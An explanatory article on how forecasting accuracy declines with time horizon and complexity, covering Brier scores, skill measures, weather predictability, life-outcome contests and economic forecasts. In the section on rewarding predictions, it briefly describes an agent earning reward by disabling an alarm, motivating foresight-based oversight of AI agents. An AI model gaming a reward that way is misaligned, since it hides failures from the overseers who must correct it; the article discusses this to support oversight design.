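# How human foresight loses accuracy with time horizon and task complexity

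## What foresight means and how its accuracy is measured

Foresight means judging an action by consequences that have not happened yet. Doctors, planners, investors and engineers depend on it. Researchers have spent decades measuring how often it is right and how quickly its accuracy falls as the consequences get further away in time.

Suppose an engineer proposes deleting a column from a company's customer database because no program seems to read it any more, and a colleague has to approve or refuse the change this afternoon. If she approves it, nothing visible happens that day. Three weeks later, the month-end billing run either goes through correctly or sends out thousands of invoices without a tax number because a forgotten script needed the column.

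The horizon of her judgement is the time between the prediction and the outcome, here three weeks. It can also be counted in steps, such as the forty further changes that other people make to the database in the meantime. Complexity depends on how many variables a system has, how strongly they interact, and how much delay, feedback and hidden state (here, the forgotten script) lie between an action and its effects.

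Time horizon and complexity often increase together, but they are separate. It is easy to work out a year ahead when a disk that fills by one gigabyte a day will be full. It is much harder to predict what two hundred programs will do in the next ten seconds when one of them locks a table that they all need.

### Three prediction tasks

The reviewer could make a plain prediction about whether the billing run will fail this month. She could also make a conditional forecast, which is a prediction of what will happen if a given action is taken, such as whether the run will fail if she lets the deletion through. Or she could make a comparison, judging whether deleting the column or keeping it for another quarter will turn out better. For a comparison, she only has to rank the options correctly and doesn't need to give probabilities.

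Skill at one of these tasks need not carry over to the others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, imagine two forecasters in 1997 estimating the chance that North Korea will have a nuclear bomb within ten years. One gives the state a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting a bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting a bomb if it does. Both arrive at 18%, so scoring only this final forecast would rate them equally, even though they disagree about both the state's survival and whether survival would lead to a bomb.

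If the reviewer underestimates the downtime of every change by half, she still puts two changes in the right order, because she underestimates both by the same proportion. But if the two changes are nearly equally good, small random errors in her judgement can reverse their order.

Most archives of forecasts consist of plain predictions. A typical question, used as an example in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018), was whether there would be substantial military conflict between China and North Korea during 2014. It came from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which competitors updated their probabilities daily but did not choose a course of action.

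Judging an agent's steps requires conditional forecasts or comparisons, which are hard to score because only the chosen option's outcome can be observed. If the reviewer refuses the deletion, nobody learns what it would have done. She approves the changes that look safe to her, so a low failure rate among them is weak evidence about the ones she rejected. Researchers address this with randomized experiments, simulated systems and board games, where they can observe the results of each choice.

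### Why anyone would reward a prediction

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task as a series of actions, such as reading a file, changing a line or running a command, choosing each action based on the results so far. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which they score the agent's behaviour with a number (the reward) and adjust the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The overseer is the person who judges the agent's actions, or a system that does so in a person's place. A step reward is a training signal for a single action, given before the final result or separately from it. If an agent had proposed to delete the column, the reviewer's verdict, turned into a number, would be a step reward.

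The evaluator could base that number on what the deletion led to. A judgement given after seeing the real or simulated outcome is hindsight feedback. It is slow and laborious, since somebody has to wait three weeks and then work out which of several hundred steps broke the billing run. The agent may also have shaped the outcome the overseer sees. For example, an agent that earns reward whenever no alarm goes off can earn it by disabling the alarm. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes foresight approval, a step reward based on the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it led to. The trained agent's performance then depends partly on how well the overseer predicts.

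### Error, benchmark and skill

One outcome is very little evidence about a forecaster. If the reviewer gives the billing run a 10% chance of failing and it fails, 10% may still have been the right number. Scoring takes many forecasts, and for probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the stated probability *f*, subtract the outcome *x* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference and average over all forecasts:

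Brier score = average of (*f* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. One who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. The scoring rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Some authors, including Merkle and Hartman, add the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so a 50% forecast scores 0.50.

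Is 0.12 a good score? Nobody can tell without a benchmark forecast, a prediction that needs no insight, such as the historical average or "no change". Suppose that the events in question happen 20% of the time, which is their base rate. Someone who always says 20% is off by 0.2 in four cases out of five and by 0.8 in the fifth:

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

Skill is the share of that error that a forecaster removes:

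skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ benchmark's error)

If predicting the base rate every time scores 0.16, a forecaster who scores 0.12 has a skill of 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 0.25. Perfect foresight would give a skill of 1, and the base rate gives 0. A forecaster who scores 0.18 has a skill of −0.125, which is worse than predicting the base rate.

A skill score depends heavily on the benchmark and is almost meaningless unless the benchmark is named. A "no change" forecast, which gives every event a 0% chance, scores 0.20 on these questions. The same forecaster has a skill of 0.40 against that benchmark and 0.52 against a constant forecast of 50%. The base rate is usually the hardest benchmark to beat. It can be slightly unfair to the forecaster because some researchers, such as Tetlock and colleagues, compute it from how often the events did happen, which nobody could have known beforehand.

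The formula works for other kinds of error too. For a cost or a duration, the average miss in dollars or days can replace the Brier score. For choosing the better of two options, random guessing is wrong half the time, so a reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time has a skill of 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40.

The skill horizon is the longest horizon at which a forecaster still beats the benchmark. The idea comes from meteorology. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) defines it as the lead time at which a weather forecast stops being more skilful than the historical distribution of the weather, as judged by a statistical test. A skill horizon therefore depends on the forecaster, the benchmark and the quantity being forecast. In the study, the same forecasting system has a considerably longer skill horizon for averages over a region and a period than for the weather at one place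 and moment. The horizon also depends somewhat on the amount of data, because a small advantage is statistically significant only with many forecasts.

### What the Brier score is made of

Two forecasters can reach the same score in different ways, and the difference matters for what one can do about it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score:

Brier score = calibration + uncertainty − resolution

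Computing the parts starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration term is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. A perfect score is zero, so Merkle and Hartman suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better name. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends on the questions, not the forecaster, and is largest when events happen half the time. Resolution is the squared gap between how often each group's events happened and the overall base rate, also averaged over all forecasts. It is high when a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that turn out differently.

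Three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, 20 of which resolve "yes". The careful forecaster and the overconfident one divide the questions into the same two groups, one of 80 questions, of which 8 resolve "yes", and one of 20, of which 12 do.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 20% for all | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
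| Careful | 10% and 60% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 5% and 90% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.125 |

The overconfident forecaster distinguishes likely from unlikely events as well as the careful one, but loses half the skill by giving exaggerated probabilities. Anyone with the forecaster's record can correct this by reading each "90%" as 60% and each "5%" as 10%, which lowers the score from 0.14 to 0.12. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the decomposition from such differences. The calibration term is the score as issued minus the corrected score (0.14 − 0.12), and resolution is the base-rate score minus the corrected score (0.16 − 0.12).

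Zhu and Ebert note in their material on forecast verification that a statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. Good calibration alone is also easy to achieve, since the base-rate forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores (2008)* makes the same point about rain forecasts, where it is not difficult to match probabilities to observed frequencies if the forecasts don't have to be informative. An overseer who approved every step as "80% likely to be useful" could be well calibrated, but an agent would learn nothing from these ratings about which steps were better.

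The split assumes repeated forecasts of the same class of event, such as rain or no rain. Merkle and Hartman point out that in a tournament that mixes elections, stock indices and disease counts, a base rate for "the first listed answer" has no substantive meaning, and the calibration and resolution figures change with the order of the answers. The steps of an AI agent are at least as mixed, so scoring an overseer this way would require asking the same question about every step, for instance whether it will cause a failure within a month.

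The Brier score also does little to separate good from bad forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose that 1% of database changes destroy data. A reviewer who always puts the risk at 0% scores 0.0100, and one who always puts it at 1% scores 0.0099. A logarithmic score separates them sharply, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it when the main worry is missing a catastrophe.

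### Bias and noise

Bias is error in the same direction across judgements, so averaging them doesn't remove it. Noise is scatter among judgements that ought to agree. Suppose a migration (moving the data to a new layout) will take ten hours. Five reviewers with a shared bias estimate 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 hours, and five noisy reviewers estimate 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16. The average squared error is nearly the same in both groups, at 16.4 and 16, but the first group's average estimate is 6 hours, four too few, while the second's is exactly 10. The errors of five real reviewers would rarely cancel exactly, but averaging more independent judgements reduces noise without reducing a shared bias.

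A forecaster can also be poorly calibrated with almost no overall bias. The overconfident forecaster in the table gives an average probability of 22%, close to the base rate of 20%, because forecasts that are too low in the large group nearly offset those that are too high in the small group.

When an overseer's ratings are used for training, the kind of error matters as much as its size. An overseer who overrates every step equally still ranks the steps correctly. But if she overrates steps that come with a confident explanation, training will reward confident explanations, and adding overseers with the same weakness won't correct the error.

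### Why raw error misleads across horizons

The slope of the Brier score against the horizon doesn't measure how foresight decays, because the expected score also depends on how likely the event is, and that changes with the horizon. Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of failing for the first time in any given year, and a forecaster knows only this. For failure within one year, she forecasts 5% and can expect a Brier score of about 0.05. Within ten years the chance is 40% and the expected score is 0.24. Within thirty years the chance is 79% and the expected score is 0.17. Her raw error rises over the first decade and later partly falls, even though her skill against the base rate is zero at every horizon.

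The same thing happens in real forecasts. Among the long-range forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored, specialists on nuclear proliferation had a Brier score of 0.02 at five years and 0.03 at ten, so their raw error rose. The base-rate benchmark rose more, from 0.02 to 0.09, so their skill relative to it increased from roughly zero to about two thirds. The five-year skill estimate is very uncertain because the Brier scores are rounded to two decimals.

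Skill scores adjust for changing base rates but not for changing questions, and people ask different things about next month than about the next decade. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav used data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, two public forecasting websites, to test in three ways whether forecasts are more accurate at shorter range. When all forecasts were pooled, those at shorter range were more accurate on Metaculus but not on PredictionBook. When questions with shorter ranges were compared to questions with longer ones, the result was unclear for Metaculus, and the shorter-range questions were not forecast more accurately on PredictionBook. When early and late forecasts on the same question were compared, the late ones were more accurate on both sites.

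Comparisons within a single question are the most trustworthy because they hold the topic fixed. They still need care, because the time left until a question closes can be related to its outcome. For example, "Will fighting break out by December?" closes early only if the answer is yes.

The number of archived forecasts falls quickly as the horizon lengthens. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked for long-range data and found mostly forecasts of one to ten years, weighted towards the short end, partly because participants want quick feedback and traders don't want to lock up their money. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* counted only eight Metaculus questions with forecasts that could be scored five years before the questions resolved. Older forecasts do little to fill the gap. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting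 exercises with horizons of ten years or more. He found that forecasters had often worded their claims too loosely to be judged, and that the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find.

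## How far ahead anyone could see: models and prediction contests

A forecaster's skill may fall as the horizon lengthens either because she makes poor use of what she knows or because the outcome depends on things that nobody in her position could know yet. Training or replacing her helps only with the first problem.

Suppose that, of all the database changes that look just like the column deletion to the reviewer, 10% break something. Her best possible forecast is 10%, and its expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she says 30% instead, she can expect a score of 0.13. The extra 0.04 is the squared gap between 30% and 10%. That part is reducible error, and the 0.09 is irreducible error. The same split works for any forecast scored by squared error:

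expected squared error = variance of the outcome given the information + squared gap between the forecast and the best forecast from that information

The word "irreducible" is a little misleading, because what is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. If the reviewer spends a week searching the company's servers, she finds the forgotten script and the 0.09 disappears. A claim that something is unpredictable therefore needs to specify who is predicting it and what they know.

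### Three ways for accuracy to decay

Mathematical models can show how fast accuracy would fall for a forecaster who makes no mistakes at all.

If 80% of any deviation from a support desk's average weekly ticket count carries over to the next week, and random events add the rest, then the best forecast after a week with 100 extra tickets is 80 above average for the next week, 64 for the second week and 41 for the fourth. One week ahead, the carried-over deviation accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the long-run variance, and new random events for the other 36%. At *h* weeks, the best forecast explains 0.8²ʰ of the variance, about 17% at four weeks and 3% at eight. This share is also the forecast's skill relative to the historical average.

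| Weeks ahead | Deviation remaining | Skill against the average | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 17% | 0.03 | 0.42 |

Both skill columns describe the same forecasts, but skill measured against "no change" rises with the time horizon while the other measure falls. A "no change" forecast assumes that all 100 extra tickets will persist, which is nearly right after one week and badly wrong after eight. Someone who used only that benchmark would conclude that this forecaster gets better the further ahead she looks.

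The decay rate depends heavily on the fraction that carries over. If that fraction is 0.95 instead of 0.8, the best forecast still explains 44% of the variance eight weeks ahead. The model assumes a fixed average and shocks that nobody can foresee. But a December rush is as foreseeable a year ahead as a month ahead, and someone who knows a new product ships in three weeks will forecast better than the formula. If the company doubles its customers, the old average becomes useless. The next section gives the measured decay for economic variables, where this kind of model is common.

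A chaotic system decays differently. Its rules contain no randomness, but small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. If errors double every *d* days, then

error after *t* days = initial error × 2^(*t*/*d*)

horizon = *d* × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

If a forecast's error doubles every three days and the forecaster can tolerate an error 16 times the initial one, the forecast is useful for 12 days. Halving the initial error extends this to 15 days, and halving it again extends it to 18. To reach 24 days, the forecaster needs measurements 16 times as accurate as the original ones.

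This model fails for large errors, because two forecasts that no longer have anything in common can't drift much further apart. It can also fail for very small errors if they grow faster than larger ones. Each halving of the initial error then adds less time to the forecast than the one before. If the first halving adds three days, the second 1.5, the third 0.75 and so on, no improvement in measurement can add more than six days in total.

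The last model treats a plan as a chain. If the plan has 20 independent links and the planner foresees each one correctly 95% of the time, she foresees the whole chain correctly 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. With 99% accuracy per link, that rises to 82%. To reach 90%, she would need about 99.5% accuracy per link.

The links in a real plan are rarely independent. If all 20 predictions depend on the same assumption about the database, they may be right or wrong together, which can raise the chance of foreseeing the whole chain to as much as 95%. Later steps can also correct earlier errors. If people repair four out of five surprises before they matter, only 1% of links do lasting damage, and the plan reaches its predicted result 82% of the time. The 36% figure assumes independent links and no corrections along the way.

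### Weather, the best-measured case

Meteorologists can check their forecasts against the actual weather every day, and they can run the same model from two slightly different starting states to see how quickly the results diverge. Lorenz (1965), in *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model*, did this with a model that reduced the atmosphere to 28 numbers and 28 equations. Small errors doubled in about four days on average, though the rate depended strongly on the weather situation. Given the observations available at the time, this implied that reasonable forecasts were possible a week ahead but not a month ahead.

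*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1960s general circulation model (a simulation of the whole atmosphere) in which errors doubled every five days. In later models, errors doubled faster.

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, distinguished between two sources of forecast error: the growth of small differences in the starting state and flaws in the model. He used 100 days of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts, made one to ten days ahead. Monday's two-day forecast and Tuesday's one-day forecast both describe Wednesday. They start from slightly different states and follow the same equations, so the growing difference between such pairs shows how fast errors would grow even if the model were perfect. The difference between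 the forecasts and the real weather grew faster because the model was also wrong.

Lorenz estimated that very small differences doubled in about 2.4 days. He concluded from the gap between the two growth rates that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. He also gave a pessimistic reading, in which more realistic models would show even faster error growth, leaving less room for improvement.

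He also did not expect every halving of the observation error to add three days. The models left out thunderstorms and smaller features, whose errors double in hours or minutes. His 1969 study indicated that, even with perfect observations of the large-scale weather, errors in these small features would within about a day cause large-scale errors comparable to the observation errors of the time. Meteorologists call this case of shrinking gains, described above, the "real" butterfly effect.

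Most later estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted are close to two weeks. Fuqing Zhang's team gave two leading forecasting systems near-perfect starting conditions for a cold surge in northern Europe and heavy rains in China, and Penn State reports that the simulations were reasonably accurate up to about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews other simulations that put the limit at 17 days in the mid-latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. Zoltan Toth gave a much higher figure, telling Physics World that skilful forecasts could reach 129 days at most. He calculated this from the time it takes to replace all the atmosphere's energy, so it is an upper bound and doesn't show that such forecasts are achievable.

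Vonich and Hakim's own experiment challenges the two-week limit more directly. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on a reconstruction of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to make the forecast more accurate. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the period that the forecast had to match. The adjusted starting states cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. When they fitted the starting states to 32 days of weather in 61 cases, forecasts stayed above a common threshold for useful skill until day 27.5.

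The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting state, but finding that state required knowing the outcome, which no forecaster does. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting states into another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on that day. Part of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather can't accept all of the adjusted inputs.

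Their follow-up makes the result harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. So one can't tell from a good fit whether the model or the starting state was wrong. In another test, they kept changes to the starting state only if the changes improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The error reduction then fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. Much of GraphCast's original improvement apparently came from compensating for its own flaws. Vonich and Hakim are now unsure whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't tell where meaningful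 correction ends and overfitting begins.

Another reason for doubt is that machine-learning weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that is supposed to impose the limit. In their first paper, Vonich and Hakim suggested that this might be realistic, and that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing error growth to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Models trained on every variable at every time step showed rapid error growth much like the system's own, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times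 worse.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, and the version that advances one hour at a time for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version reuses its own output 24 times for each day it forecasts, which gives errors more chances to accumulate and could explain part of the difference. This reuse can't be the whole explanation in the artificial system, because models given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step.

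If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, a model can forecast large-scale weather well by learning the average effect of small processes without tracking them. Such a model is poorly suited to testing whether small processes limit predictability. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than is often assumed, but nobody has yet made accurate, detailed daily forecasts a month ahead.

Forecasts of less detailed quantities can reach further ahead. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue that machine-learning forecasts deteriorate beyond two weeks largely because the models are trained to predict fine details that are no longer predictable. Their model, which predicts only slowly varying components of the weather, performed about as well overall as the leading physics-based system and beat it on several measures at five to six weeks.

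### Contests to predict people's lives

Social scientists can give many teams the same data and see how well the best team predicts people's lives. They can't run a near-perfect model against itself, as Lorenz did, because nobody has equations for a human life.

The largest such contest was the Fragile Families Challenge. According to the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), it used a survey that had followed more than 4,000 US families for 15 years. The 160 teams received data collected between a child's birth and age nine and predicted six outcomes at age 15 that the organisers had withheld. Their approaches ranged from established social theory to machine learning with many variables.

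Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that even the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique, so choosing better among the available techniques would probably not have helped much.

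Comparing skill across outcomes takes some care because their base rates differ. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the frequencies of the three yes-or-no outcomes in the training data as 21% for layoff, 23% for job training and 6% for eviction. Always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of about 0.166 for layoff and 0.056 for eviction, so lowering the score by 0.005 would count as a skill of 0.03 for layoff but 0.09 for eviction.

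The winning team's error is the sum of the error that no method could have removed using the survey and the error from what the team failed to learn from it. The contest measures only the sum, so the poor result doesn't prove that the outcomes were unpredictable. With more families, the same methods might have found weaker patterns, and other questions might have captured something important that the survey missed. But no survey that ends at age nine can record a parent's illness when the child is twelve. The agreement among 160 teams doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because they all worked from the same families and answers.

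Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out what was missing (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). An earlier version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), combines the interviews with a mathematical decomposition of prediction error. It concludes that researchers should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Interviews are well suited to finding causes that a questionnaire missed, but they are weaker evidence of how much the missing information would improve accuracy, because people can usually find an explanation for how a life turned out once they know the result.

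Predictions were also poor for outcomes beyond the six in the Challenge. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) applied an automated procedure to hundreds of outcomes and found that machine learning predicted little better than a simple method. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* used basic social and demographic facts to predict how long individuals would live. The best model explained 1.3% of the variance, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. This is strong evidence that those facts reveal little about one person's lifespan, but it doesn't show how well someone with that person's medical file could predict it.

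### Predicting what will spread

In a social cascade, people adopt something because others have adopted it, as when they share a post on a social network. Small early differences can have large effects, so a cascade's final size is hard to predict.

*Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011) tested how predictable cascades are in simulated networks. A few randomly chosen agents switched from one state to another, and the size of the cascade was the share of the population that eventually followed. Features known in advance explained 32% of the variance in cascade size in random networks, 40% in "small-world" networks (where most links are local but a few shortcuts connect distant agents) and 46% in "scale-free" networks (where a few agents have very many links).

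More information might have explained the remaining 54% to 68% of the variance. In the standard version of such a model, each agent switches once enough of its neighbours have switched, so anyone who knew every link, every agent's threshold and the first few adopters could calculate the cascade exactly. The unexplained variance therefore reflects what the predictors left out, though the same result in a real network might look like evidence of inherent randomness.

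In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the two sources of error for Twitter. They predicted how widely real posts would spread, then simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network resembling Twitter to estimate how accurate such predictions could realistically become. The estimated limit was close to the accuracy they had achieved with real data. They expect the limit to be lower for social systems where data are harder to get.

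This is stronger evidence of a limit than poor results in a prediction contest, because it compares actual predictions with an estimate of the best achievable ones. But the estimate depends on how closely the simulated network resembles Twitter and on what the simulation treats as chance. If a celebrity has already decided to share a post tomorrow, an assistant who knows this can predict the post's spread better than a model that treats her decision as random.

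## The record of economic and corporate forecasts

Archives of economic forecasts hold predictions of the same quantity at several horizons, which makes the horizons easier to compare. Every quarter since 1968, academic and private-sector economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters have given forecasts for the current quarter and each of the next four. The company Consensus Economics collects professional forecasts for up to six quarters ahead. Researchers can therefore compare forecasts of a single quarter's growth rate made twelve, nine, six and three months before.

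Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir (2018) note in *Predicting Inflation* that members of the US panel stay for about six years on average and skip some rounds. Researchers therefore usually score the panel's average or median forecast.

### Testing how far ahead forecasts are informative

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, estimated the skill horizon of the Consensus forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area. Their benchmark forecast is the average of the quantity being forecast. Their null hypothesis, the claim that they try to reject, is that the forecasters do no better than this average:

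expected squared error of the forecast ≥ variance of the outcome

Breitung and Knüppel test the null hypothesis that the forecasters' skill is zero or negative. They start with forecasts for the current quarter, whose final figures aren't available yet. If they can reject the hypothesis there, they test the next quarter, and they continue until they reach a horizon where they can't reject it. The longest informative horizon is the one just before that.

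They used two tests at each step. The error test compares the squared error with the variance. Its standard version is weak. In simulations with 50 observations and a forecast that contained information, it detected the information in 12% of runs, compared with 71% for their adjusted version. The correlation test checks whether outcomes tend to be higher when forecasts are higher, and ignores constant bias.

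Suppose that quarterly growth has a variance of 0.36, and that a panel's forecasts follow its ups and downs but are half a point too high on average. The bias adds 0.25 to the mean squared error. If the remaining misses add 0.20, the total is 0.45, which is worse than the 0.36 from always predicting average growth. These forecasts fail the error test but can pass the correlation test, and subtracting half a point from them would make them useful.

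The data covered up to 79 quarters between 1996 and 2016, but only 48 for the euro area. Across countries, forecasts of quarter-on-quarter GDP growth were informative up to a median of 1.5 quarters ahead on the error test and 2 on the correlation test. Most countries were between one and three quarters, though the correlation test gave four for France and five for Italy. Forecasts of private consumption did worse on the error test, with a median of half a quarter. In Japan and the UK, they did not detectably beat the average even for the current quarter.

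The forecasters seem to know that they can't predict inflation far ahead. In 2016, their longer-range forecasts of US inflation settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the whole period. Under the previous section's model of fading shocks, long-range forecasts should be close to the average, and doing this keeps the forecasters' long-range error close to the benchmark's.

Forecasts can stay informative for longer when governments announce important changes early. Breitung and Knüppel first excluded periods with large changes in value-added tax in Japan and the UK. When they included them, forecasts of consumption were informative for at least six quarters in both countries. Consumption tends to rise just before a tax increase and fall when it takes effect, so an early announcement lets forecasters predict some of the movement.

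The forecasts probably contain some information beyond two quarters that the tests miss because the samples are small. In one simulation, the information in the forecasts faded quickly but never quite disappeared. Even with 100 quarters of data, the tests most often put the longest informative horizon at one quarter, and hardly ever at four or more. In the real data, the tests could easily miss a small advantage at four or five quarters, but they would probably detect a large one.

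The original tests compared the forecasts with the average over the whole test period. In the published version, Breitung and Knüppel (2021) added tests against the average of the data available when each forecast was made, but still concluded that the forecasts were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. The original tests also assume that the true average stays constant. If average growth falls halfway through the period and forecasters notice, they can beat the whole-period average at long horizons without predicting any individual quarter well.

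### Why inflation looks easier to predict

Breitung and Knüppel found a median horizon of three quarters for inflation, longer than for GDP. But the inflation forecasts were for year-on-year rates. Each of these is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, and forecasters already know some of those.

Forecasters know three of the four quarterly rates that make up the current quarter's year-on-year rate. They know two for the next quarter and one for the quarter after that. If quarterly rates vary independently and by the same amount, someone who fills in the average for every unknown rate has a skill of 0.75 for the current quarter, 0.50 for the next and 0.25 for the one after, without any foresight. Consensus Economics also collects its forecasts late in the quarter, when at least one month of price data is available, which gives some skill three quarters ahead as well.

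The measured horizon of three quarters is therefore about what we would expect if forecasters know something about the current quarter and nothing about the next. The Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018) gives the same interpretation. An earlier study by Galbraith and Tkacz, which Breitung and Knüppel cite, found a similar effect for GDP. Forecasts of quarter-on-quarter growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while those of year-on-year growth were informative for about four quarters.

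Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir avoided the problem by scoring the US panel on quarter-on-quarter inflation between 1995 and 2010. They compared the panel's median forecast with the median of the last 20 published rates and with a "no change" forecast, which repeats the latest rate. The table gives the average miss in percentage points.

| Quarter being forecast | Panel | Median of last 20 rates | "No change" |
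|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.89 | 1.45 | 1.81 |
| Next | 1.44 | 1.46 | 2.06 |
| Two ahead | 1.51 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| Three ahead | 1.49 | 1.48 | 2.06 |
| Four ahead | 1.49 | 1.48 | 2.03 |

The economists' inflation forecasts were much more accurate than the median of past rates for the current quarter, but no more accurate for later quarters. Four quarters ahead, they still had a skill of 0.27 against a forecast of "no change", but only because the latest inflation rate predicts later rates so poorly.

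Central banks may also make inflation harder to predict by acting on forecasts. Suppose economists forecast 4% inflation, and the central bank raises interest rates until inflation returns to its 2% target. The 4% forecast looks wrong, though it may have been right about what would have happened without the rate rise. An economist who expects the bank to succeed will forecast 2% every time and also show no skill against the average. A short skill horizon for inflation is therefore weak evidence about how well economists can judge the effects of a rate rise, because judging those effects requires a conditional forecast. The Bundesbank recommends reading the three-year projections of the euro area's central banks more as scenarios than as forecasts at longer horizons, because they depend on assumed interest rates.

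### Forecasting a downturn

The US survey also asks for the probability that GDP will fall in each quarter, so researchers can separate calibration from resolution, the ability to tell quarters with a decline from quarters without one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) examined the panel's average probabilities for 195 quarters between 1971 and 2019. GDP fell in 16% of those quarters. The probabilities were reasonably well calibrated at every horizon, but resolution declined sharply as the horizon lengthened, and four quarters ahead the forecasts had almost none.

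Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared the panel's scores with those of one of its most frequent members, using 61 quarters in which this person gave forecasts. GDP fell in 23% of these quarters, so always forecasting a 23% chance of a fall would score 0.177.

| Quarters ahead | Panel's Brier score | Panel's skill | Panel's resolution | Member's Brier score | Member's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
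| 1 | 0.118 | 0.33 | 0.104 | 0.143 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.207 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.212 | −0.20 |

The panel's forecasts four quarters ahead were only as accurate as the base rate. An individual member's forecasts were already less accurate than the base rate at two quarters. The exact figures are uncertain because GDP fell in only about 14 of the 61 quarters, but the loss of resolution agrees with the results from the larger sample.

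The panel's advantage over its member suggests that averaging removed a good deal of noise, though one person can't represent everyone. Measuring noise properly requires following many forecasters over time. If one economist puts the risk at 10% and another at 30%, they may always interpret such data differently, or one of them may have given an unusual answer that day. *Quantifying noise in survey expectations* (2023) explains that a single round of forecasts can't distinguish between these possibilities, but repeated forecasts by the same people can. An earlier version, *Quantifying noise* (Juodis and Kucinskas, 2019), found that noise among professional forecasters was "large and pervasive".

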